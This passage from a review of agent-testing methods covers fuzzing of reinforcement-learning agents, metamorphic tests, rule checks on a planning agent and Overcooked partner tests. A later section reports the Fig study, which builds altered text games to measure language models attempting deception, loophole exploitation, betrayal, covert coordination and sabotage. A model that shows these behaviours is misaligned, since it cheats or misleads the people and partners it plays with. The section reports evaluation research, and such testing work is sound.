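| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

The frequent value of 2.0 is probably the smallest number of groups the procedure can return, so MDPFuzz's 291 failures in CARLA were about as similar as this measure can show. Random testing found fewer failures there but more kinds. SeqDivFuzz's result in BipedalWalker shows that varied starts do not always produce varied failures. The methods also found failures from almost entirely different stored states, so a tester who has the resources should use more than one method.

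### Retraining on the failures

Developers may want to use the failures to improve the agent. Kang and colleagues tried this in BipedalWalker by training the agent further on a mixture of 10,000 steps from failed runs and 90,000 ordinary steps, with extra weight on the failures. They then searched the retrained agent again with every method. The table gives the change in the number of failures found, so a negative number is an improvement:

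| Source of the failures | Same method searches again | Random testing searches | MDPFuzz searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −8% | −24% |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | −20% |
| QDFuzz | −42% | +15% | +31% |
| G-Model | −14% | +28% | +15% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% | +26% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | −7% |

The repair based on QDFuzz's failures was the best when tested with QDFuzz's own search, but random testing and MDPFuzz found more failures in the repaired agent than in the original. The agent had become better at the situations QDFuzz tends to find and worse at others. Only the repair based on SeqDivFuzz's failures improved the agent under all six searches, by 2% to 80%. For unexplained reasons, some counts were much lower in this experiment than in the main comparison. For example, QDFuzz found 2,418 failures in the original agent, compared with 7,330 in the main comparison.

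After retraining on SeqDivFuzz's failures, the agent failed from 16 (1.6%) of the 1,000 random starts used to select the agents. Kang and colleagues report that 14 of these (1.4% of all the starts) were new failures, which the original agent had handled. So the retraining apparently fixed about 14 starts and broke about 14 others. Retraining on MDPFuzz's failures apparently fixed about 12 and broke about 9. These numbers are small, and the study includes no agent that received the same extra training on ordinary steps alone, so it's unclear how much of the change came from training on the failures.

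### Checking failures with a second policy

A search for failures also tends to find situations that no agent could survive, such as a Breakout ball launched horizontally. Pang and colleagues tried to prevent this by restricting the mutations. Kang and colleagues instead ran a second, separately trained policy from each state in which the agent had failed, and counted the failure only if the second policy succeeded. From random starts, their second policies failed 0% of the time in MountainCar and BipedalWalker, and 2.5% of the time in CARLA.

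In a deterministic game, this check never counts an impossible task as an agent's failure, because the second policy has completed the task. The check is less conclusive in CARLA. Mazouni and Gotlieb found no way to control all of the simulator's randomness, so the second policy may succeed because the traffic happens to behave differently.

The check wrongly discards a failure when the state is solvable but both policies fail. This could be common if the policies share a weakness, for example because they learned from similar training situations. If most training methods produced Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle, a second agent would often fail against the frozen opponent too, and the check would discard the fault that testers found by hand.

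In CARLA, the tested agent failed from about 72 of 1,000 random starts and the second policy from about 25, so the check would discard at most about a third of the agent's failures. Some of the discarded states might really be impossible. But a fuzzer searches for difficult states, where the second policy probably fails more often, so the check may penalise the methods that are best at finding hard but solvable situations. Running several different second policies and counting a state as solvable if any of them succeeds would reduce this problem.

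### Comparing a state with an easier version

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to identify avoidable failures without a second policy. The method compares the agent's results in an easier and a harder version of a situation. If the agent fails in the easier version but succeeds in the harder one, the failure was avoidable.

A state $t$ is a *relaxation* of state $s$ if any policy for $s$ can be adapted to do at least as well from $t$. Let $F_\pi(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ fails from $s$, and $F^*(s)$ the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. A relaxation guarantees $F^*(t) \le F^*(s)$. If the agent fails more often from the easier state, so that $F_\pi(s) < F_\pi(t)$, then

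$$F^*(t) \le F^*(s) \le F_\pi(s) < F_\pi(t),$$

which means that some other policy would fail less often from $t$ than this one does.

For example, in Highway, one of their games, the agent drives along a two-lane road where the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes. Suppose it starts in the right lane behind a slow car, while a fast car approaches in the left lane. The agent brakes, stays in its lane and reaches the end of the road. The tester then resets the game, deletes the slow car and uses the same random seed, so the other cars are the same. This time the agent moves into the left lane and the fast car hits it. The agent could have avoided the crash by repeating its actions from the first run, because deleting a car put nothing new in its way.

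The tool π-fuzz collects varied game states by taking random walks from stored ones. If the agent fails from a state, π-fuzz adds cars at a safe distance, up to 500 times, to find a harder version that the agent survives. If the agent succeeds, it can remove cars to find an easier version in which the agent fails. The changes have to be small. Large ones would reveal few faults, because an agent that copes with heavy traffic will rarely crash on an empty road.

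Highway is simple enough to calculate exactly which failures were avoidable. For individual runs with a fixed random seed, this calculation found an average of 79.8 avoidable failures among the collected states, and the comparison with harder versions identified 71.2 of them. The method misses some real faults because it cannot always find a harder version that the agent survives. In LunarLander, at least half of the agent's failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a fault would have greatly exaggerated the agent's faults. Many of these states came from random walks in the middle of a game, where a safe landing may already have been impossible, so the share of unavoidable failures could be lower for ordinary starting states.

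The method depends on the tester correctly judging which states are easier. In LunarLander, Eniser and colleagues lowered the ground to give the agent more time, and in BipedalWalker they smoothed it. These choices are plausible, but the agent can't simply repeat its old actions as it can in Highway. In Pong, one reason to think that the frozen opponent is easier is that people did better against it, although they had practised the normal game first.

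Other metamorphic relations compare the agent's actions instead of its success. Gross and colleagues suggest that a spacecraft should use more thrust when gravity increases. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) expresses expert knowledge as relations between states and actions, without assuming that any particular action is correct. Finding faults with such rules is harder because several actions may be equally good. Eniser and colleagues tested a rule that the agent should keep its action when a situation becomes slightly easier. In Highway, it identified only 40.3 of the avoidable failures.

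*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) describes how to construct easier and harder states automatically in classical planning, where a formal model specifies what every action does. Atari games don't come with such a model, so a tester would still have to decide by hand which changes make the game easier.

### Searches and hand-written requirements

Fuzzers can find failures that nobody suspected, but only those their pass criterion covers. A search for lost balls would never have revealed that Foley and colleagues' Breakout agents couldn't aim at an arbitrary tunnel, because the agents could ignore the tunnel and keep the ball in play. To discover this, someone had to state what an agent with the claimed ability should do.

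A hand-written test is also easier to interpret. If an agent can't finish a tunnel on the left, the tester knows which claim is in doubt. A list of 11,945 terrains on which a robot falls doesn't show why it falls. Kang and colleagues examined a few of these falls and found that one group began with unstable support at low speed and ended in a forward fall, while another ended in a backward fall. To establish the cause, a tester would have to change one feature of the terrain at a time, as in the tests of objects in Atari games.

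The search deliberately favours difficult states, so the share of failures it finds does not measure how often the agent fails in normal use. Randomly chosen starting states can provide that estimate if they resemble the situations the agent will meet.

A tester could combine the two approaches by writing a requirement for Breakout, such as removing the last brick within 200 steps, and letting a fuzzer vary the brick, the ball's position and its direction. Toybox already allows all three changes. In the original game, the fuzzer should alter only memory cells whose meaning is known, since random changes to the RAM could corrupt the game instead of making it difficult. JAXtari's speed would be especially useful here, because even a simple search in BipedalWalker benefited greatly from running more tests.

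## Tests for agents that plan, cooperate or use language

Most of the Atari agents in the earlier tests choose each action directly from the screen and play against opponents that follow fixed rules. Other game-playing agents plan several moves ahead, cooperate with a partner, or talk to other players. Testing these agents requires preparing more than the game state and checking more than the next few moves.

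### Checking a planning agent's predictions

In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) tested an agent that plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game they had built on the StarCraft 2 engine. Each player has a base in the top lane and another in the bottom lane. Every 30 seconds, each player chooses a lane and buys buildings there. The buildings produce three types of soldiers, which march towards the enemy base and fight without further orders. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If no base has been destroyed after 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

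The agent chooses its purchases by searching a tree of possible futures. A learned transition model $\hat T$ predicts the state 30 seconds later from the current state and both players' purchases, and a learned value function $\hat V$ estimates the probability of winning. A third component limits the search to promising purchases, since there can be thousands. The agent looks two rounds ahead and assumes that the opponent will reply as harmfully as possible. With $a$ and $a'$ for its own purchases in the two rounds and $b$ and $b'$ for the opponent's, it chooses

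$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\,\min_{b}\,\max_{a'}\,\min_{b'}\; \hat V\big(\hat T(\hat T(s,a,b),a',b')\big).$$

Lam and colleagues assume that the search itself is sound, so mistakes must come from the learned components. They test these by adapting CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020 for testing language software. The tester writes a rule describing something the predictions should never contain, and a database query finds every violation in the stored trees. There are three kinds of rule:

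- *Static state rules* check a single predicted state. For example, a lane can't contain soldiers of a type that no building there produces.
- *Transition rules* compare a predicted state with the one before it. A base's health, for instance, can never rise.
- *Symmetry rules* compare the predictions for a state and its mirror image. Swapping the two lanes should swap the predictions.

Only the symmetry rules need an edited state. The tester gives that state to the learned components but does not resume the game from it, because these rules check only the agent's predictions.

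The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against several agents that don't plan ahead, but the developers applied the method to one game that it lost. Its trees for the 29 decisions in that game contained 103,520 predicted transitions. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, the enemy's top base gained more than five health points. In 663 predicted states, a soldier called an Immortal appeared without a building to produce it, and 611 of these states came from the agent's last decision before it lost. The developers found only two violations of the same rule for Banelings, a cheaper soldier that the agent bought more often. They suspect the agent had too little practice with Immortals.

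These counts depend on how much error a rule allows. A base has 2,000 health points, so a gain of six is a small violation. Another rule, against damage to an enemy base in a lane where the agent had no buildings, was violated 6,311 times. As printed, this rule has no tolerance, so it would count even the loss of a fraction of a point.

The counts also don't show how many errors led to a bad purchase. If the agent estimates a 70% chance of winning after one purchase and 55% after another, an error of five points in either estimate doesn't change its choice. A tester could find the errors that matter by correcting the impossible predictions, repeating the search and checking whether the agent chooses differently.

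To find out whether other people could write such rules, Lam and colleagues recruited seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never used the system. After a 30-minute introduction, the students wrote 126 rules in the rest of a two-hour session. Of these, 98 followed from the game's rules, 12 described things that are usually true, and 16 were wrong. The most common kind, with 26 examples, concerned impossible wins and losses, such as a chance of winning after the agent has already lost a base. About two thirds of the usable rules were not adapted from the handout or based on the example trees. The students could write valid tests quickly, but the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether they would have found fewer faults by watching games.

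The method requires a search tree whose states people can read, so Lam and colleagues exclude agents like MuZero, which plans with learned internal codes. A tester can still change the game and check such an agent's moves, but can't write a rule about base health if no entry in the tree represents base health.

### Unit tests with a partner in Overcooked

When two players share a task, the right action can depend on the partner. Knott, Carroll and colleagues studied this in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked (*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, 2021). Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it for 20 points.

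The agent experiences its partner as part of the environment. If $T$ gives the next state from both players' actions and $\pi_H$ is the partner's policy, the agent faces the transition probabilities

$$P_H(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_H(b \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

A tester can therefore change what follows from the agent's actions by replacing the partner, without editing the kitchen or its rules.

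Knott and colleagues wrote tests for ten kinds of situation and sorted them by what the agent must cope with:

| Test category | Example | The agent passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual state | A finished soup is standing on the counter | Picks it up and delivers it |
| Particular partner | The partner insists on delivering a soup, and the agent is in the way | Moves aside |
| Particular partner, recognisable only from memory | The partner has stopped moving | Takes over the partner's work |

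In the last category, an agent can't tell from a single observation whether its partner has left the keyboard or just paused. The agents had recurrent memories, so they could in principle learn the difference during the run. Each situation had several versions with small changes, such as different positions for the chefs. Each test consisted of 50 runs with a time limit, and the score was the average share of successes.

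The researchers discarded situations in which the right action was unclear. If the partner is holding a dish, for example, the agent should fetch an onion, but if the partner is holding nothing, fetching either an onion or a dish may be reasonable. The researchers got ideas for tests by watching trained agents and playing with them, then wrote the final suite for four new kitchens to avoid tailoring the method to the kitchens they had practised on.

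A hand-written planning program, run at full strength as a check on the tests, passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests, so most of the situations were solvable. But the program has almost no memory, so many of the memory tests apparently don't require memory.

None of the trained agents scored above 65%. Knott and colleagues had trained them with PPO alongside simulated partners of two types, imitation models that copy recorded human play and planning programs with human-like limitations. They used five training replicates for each method. To measure average reward, they paired each agent with 20 other simulated partners, ten of each type. The two measures often disagreed about which training method was better:

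| Change to training | Effect on the tests | Effect on average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start games from situations in recorded human play | Better in nearly every comparison | None with imitation partners, worse with planning partners |
| One planning partner in place of one imitation partner | Better on state tests, similar or worse on the others | Almost none |
| Many imitation partners in place of one | Better | Better |
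| Many planning partners in place of one | None or worse | None or worse |
| A mixture of both types in place of imitation partners only | About the same | Better |

The improvement in the last row came entirely from one kitchen, a narrow corridor called Bottleneck. The 20 partners used to measure reward were a mixture of the two types, which may have favoured agents trained with a mixture.

The mismatch between rewards and test results is even clearer for the simulated partners. The best imitation models averaged 71.8 points of reward, a little less than the planning programs' 77.7, but they passed only 21% of the state tests, compared with 81% for the planning programs. From the rewards alone, a developer would have had little idea that the imitation models couldn't handle a soup left on the counter.

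An agent with a higher test score isn't necessarily the better partner. The suite doesn't weight situations by how often they occur, so an agent might handle rare cases well and everyday cooking badly. Knott and colleagues had tried testing with real people, but human behaviour varied so much that they would have needed very large samples. An automatic search for difficult partners, if it didn't restrict their behaviour, could produce one that stands at the serving counter and prevents even a perfect agent from scoring.

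### Fig's altered games for language models

Language models can play many text games without special training, and researchers want to know when they cooperate, lie or cheat. Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, built a system that turns a description of such a behaviour into games that give a model an opportunity to show it. The system works in six steps:

1. A language model defines the behaviour, divides it into at most 15 narrower ones and writes a *rubric*, a set of criteria for recognising it in a record of the game.
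2. A language model selects suitable games from a catalogue of 135 text games and invents new ones.
3. For each game, a language model proposes changes that make the behaviour useful but leave the player an alternative.
4. A coding agent programs the altered game, its opponents and automatic checks for the behaviour.
5. Two scripted players try the game, one that shows the behaviour and one that avoids it. Fig rejects the game if their actions or outcomes are identical.
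6. The model under test plays with the instruction to win.

Gu and colleagues tried this method with six behaviours. It produced 177 working scenarios from 436 pairings of a catalogue game with a behaviour, plus 27 from invented games. Five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, played each scenario three times.

Fig can alter the game engine, the opponents or the *context*, which is the text that the tested model receives. Only some of these alterations change the game state:

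| Alteration | Example | Does it change the game state? |
|---|---|---|
| Engine, values | A player starts with different resources | Yes |
| Engine, rules | An auction no longer limits a player's total bids | No, it changes how the game computes the next state |
| Opponent | A partner believes any promise | No, it changes how the partner acts in a given state |
| Context, briefing | The instructions tell the player to honour an agreement | No, it changes what the player knows or is supposed to do |
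| Context, history | Someone inserts or removes earlier messages | No, if only the tested model's copy changes |

Editing the model's copy of the history, like painting over an Atari screen, changes what the model sees but not the game itself. The other players still respond to what really happened, so the conversation may stop making sense.

### Fig's paired comparisons

Across all 204 scenarios, the models attempted the target behaviour in 45.2% of games on average. This figure doesn't measure the effect of the alterations, because the models might have behaved the same way in the original games. Fig could create a *control*, a matching game without the alteration, for 60 of the catalogue scenarios. In many of the others, the alteration creates the only opportunity for the behaviour, so a game without it would offer no useful comparison.

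Each altered game and its control used the same model, trial number and limit on decisions. If $a$ is 1 when the model attempted the behaviour and 0 when it did not, the effect in scenario $g$ for model $m$ and trial $t$ is

$$d_{gmt} = a_{gmt}^{\text{altered}} - a_{gmt}^{\text{control}}.$$

Gu and colleagues averaged these differences over trials, then models, then scenarios, and finally gave the six behaviours equal weight:

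| Behaviour | Scenarios with controls | Rise in attempts, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 16 | 14.7 | −2.7 to 35.1 |
| Exploiting a loophole | 7 | 20.0 | 1.1 to 44.4 |
| Deception | 12 | 5.9 | −4.5 to 17.6 |
| Covert coordination | 7 | −0.2 | −4.3 to 3.8 |
| Betrayal | 8 | 9.4 | −15.2 to 31.9 |
| Sabotage | 10 | 16.0 | 2.0 to 32.0 |
| Average | 60 | 10.9 | 4.2 to 18.1 |

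The evidence for an average rise is fairly strong, but the intervals for four of the six behaviours include zero. The share of games in which a model fully carried out the behaviour rose by 7.3 points, with an interval that also barely includes zero.

One of the largest effects came from an auction in which the player has 100 coins to bid on three items. The control rejects bids of 70, 70 and 0 because they total more than 100. The altered game checks each bid separately and accepts them. Attempts to exploit this rose from 2 of 15 games to 13 of 15. However, the player in the altered game was also told about the new rule and faced a scripted opponent instead of a language model. Any of these differences could have contributed, so as a test of the loophole alone, this is a fat-hand intervention. Most of Fig's scenarios have the same problem, since 168 of the 177 in the catalogue combine several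 types of alteration.

Changing only the wording of the instructions can have an effect of similar size. Adding an instruction to explore the game's mechanics raised the models' attempt rate from 47.3% to 57.1% across 168 scenarios. To measure the effect of a change to the game, a tester therefore has to keep the instructions identical.

### Labelling behaviour described in words

A program can detect a lost ball from the game state, but it can't always recognise a betrayal. Fig therefore uses a language model, GPT-6-Luna, as a judge. It reads the record of each game and decides whether the player attempted the behaviour, carried it out and achieved the intended result. Where possible, an automatic check also looks for evidence in the game's own data, such as an accepted bid above the limit. If $M$ is the result of the automatic checks and $S$ the judge's verdict, the final label is

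$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = 1, \\ S & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Gu and colleagues chose this rule because the checks produce few false positives but miss many real cases. The checks can add to the cases the judge found but can't remove any, so false positives from the judge will inflate the measured rate of deception.

The judge agreed with a human reviewer about attempts in 49 of 57 games (86%), about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other (17 of 20, or 85%). Disagreement in 14% of games is still a lot when measuring an effect of 10.9 points. Random mistakes would mostly make the effect look smaller, but mistakes that are more common in the altered games could make an effect appear where there is none.

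Success was particularly hard to define. The rubric for cooperation required a mutually beneficial outcome, and the judge sometimes took this to mean winning. In Avalon, a game of hidden roles, the judge found 15 cases of cooperation but counted only two as successful, mostly because the cooperating player was later assassinated. Models can also misunderstand the game, and the judge can't treat the resulting actions as informed choices. In an invented game called Lantern Berths, one model misread the number of players at a location as a payoff, wrongly concluded that an ally had defected, and tried to recruit new partners.

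The Tug-of-War agent demonstrably uses the entries in its search tree to choose its moves, but a tester can't assume that a language model uses its stated beliefs in the same way. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) asked three small language models to state their beliefs about the opponent's hidden cards or dice at each decision, in a separate request from the one for their action. Where the models' actions responded to the game at all, the rate at which they matched the best response to the stated belief ranged from 4 percentage points below chance to 19 above. The two requests described the opponent differently, so this result doesn't prove that the models ignored their own beliefs.

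Kingston and colleagues' results also give testers a reason to check that a model responds to the game state before interpreting a test. They examined 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which a near-optimal player would vary its action with the state. In ten of them, the model always chose the same action when it had the same options. If a tester edited one object in such a game and the model's action stayed the same, the tester would learn nothing about that object in particular. Giving the models a memory of earlier play usually made their actions more varied.

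### Partners who react and games that don't repeat

Language-model players may answer differently each time, which makes it harder to compare an altered game with an unaltered one. Li, Liu and colleagues measured this in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) using Werewolf, a game in which players discuss who is secretly a werewolf and vote to eliminate suspects. They saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the days from there. Even when they changed nothing, 14.2% of the other players' votes differed from the original game.

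The researchers rewrote one player's messages in simpler or more elaborate language while preserving the content, so they changed the wording and not the state of the game. This changed about four percentage points more of the votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but the effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without the unaltered replays, the researchers could have mistaken ordinary variation for a much larger effect of the wording.

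Reloading a saved game can have side effects too. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests how well language models predict how a simulated civilisation will develop, uses four versions of each saved game: an untouched control, a second untouched run, a real edit, and a placebo edit that should make no relevant difference. If the placebo changes the outcome as much as the real edit does, the tester can't attribute the change to the real edit. The same design would suit tests of how a model plays.

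Partners who react to the agent make it hard to keep a test both controlled and realistic. A scripted opponent gives every model tested the same opportunity, but human reviewers rated only 13 of 30 games with Fig's fully scripted opponents as realistic. Gu and colleagues then used scripts for the crucial moves and a language model for the rest, and the figure rose to 29 of 30. These ratings are rough, because the first two reviewers often disagreed and a third settled the difficult cases. The script and the language model can also contradict each other. In one trading game, the language model announced that cooperation was over, but the script still handed over the promised goods once the player accepted the deal.

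### Memory that the tester can't read

A language model's memory of a game consists of the earlier conversation and, in many current systems, private reasoning that the provider stores but does not show. Restoring the game state without this memory can leave the model much less capable. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this effect in unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The benchmark's standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

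As with a recurrent Atari agent, a tester who edits a game midway has to leave the model with either outdated or missing memories. Here, though, the tester can't read what the model has stored. Editing before the first move is again safer.

Checking whether the model detected the edit can also help, because a model that detects an edit but plays badly afterwards has a different problem from one that never detected it. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) includes a task in which the environment changes partway through, and the player has to report the change and identify the frame in which it occurred.

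### Why the Atari results don't carry over

The agents that failed against Pong's frozen opponent were small networks that had learned one game from its rewards. Language models learn from large amounts of text before they play, and they can revise their plans during a game. The agents' failures are therefore weak evidence about how a current language model would react to an altered game. Kingston and colleagues' results don't settle the question either, because the models they tested had 12 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

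Some current models do very well in games they have not seen before. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on non-public games using the standard software. With OpenAI's memory features, it scored 98.6% at the same reasoning setting and 99.9% at its best setting. With those features, it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

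These scores are strong evidence that the model can work out the rules of a new game. But the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize doesn't edit their state to see how a model responds. The model might keep using a rule it had worked out even after a tester changed it, or it might rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right object. Finding out would require changing the rule or the cue and comparing the model's play with unaltered runs.
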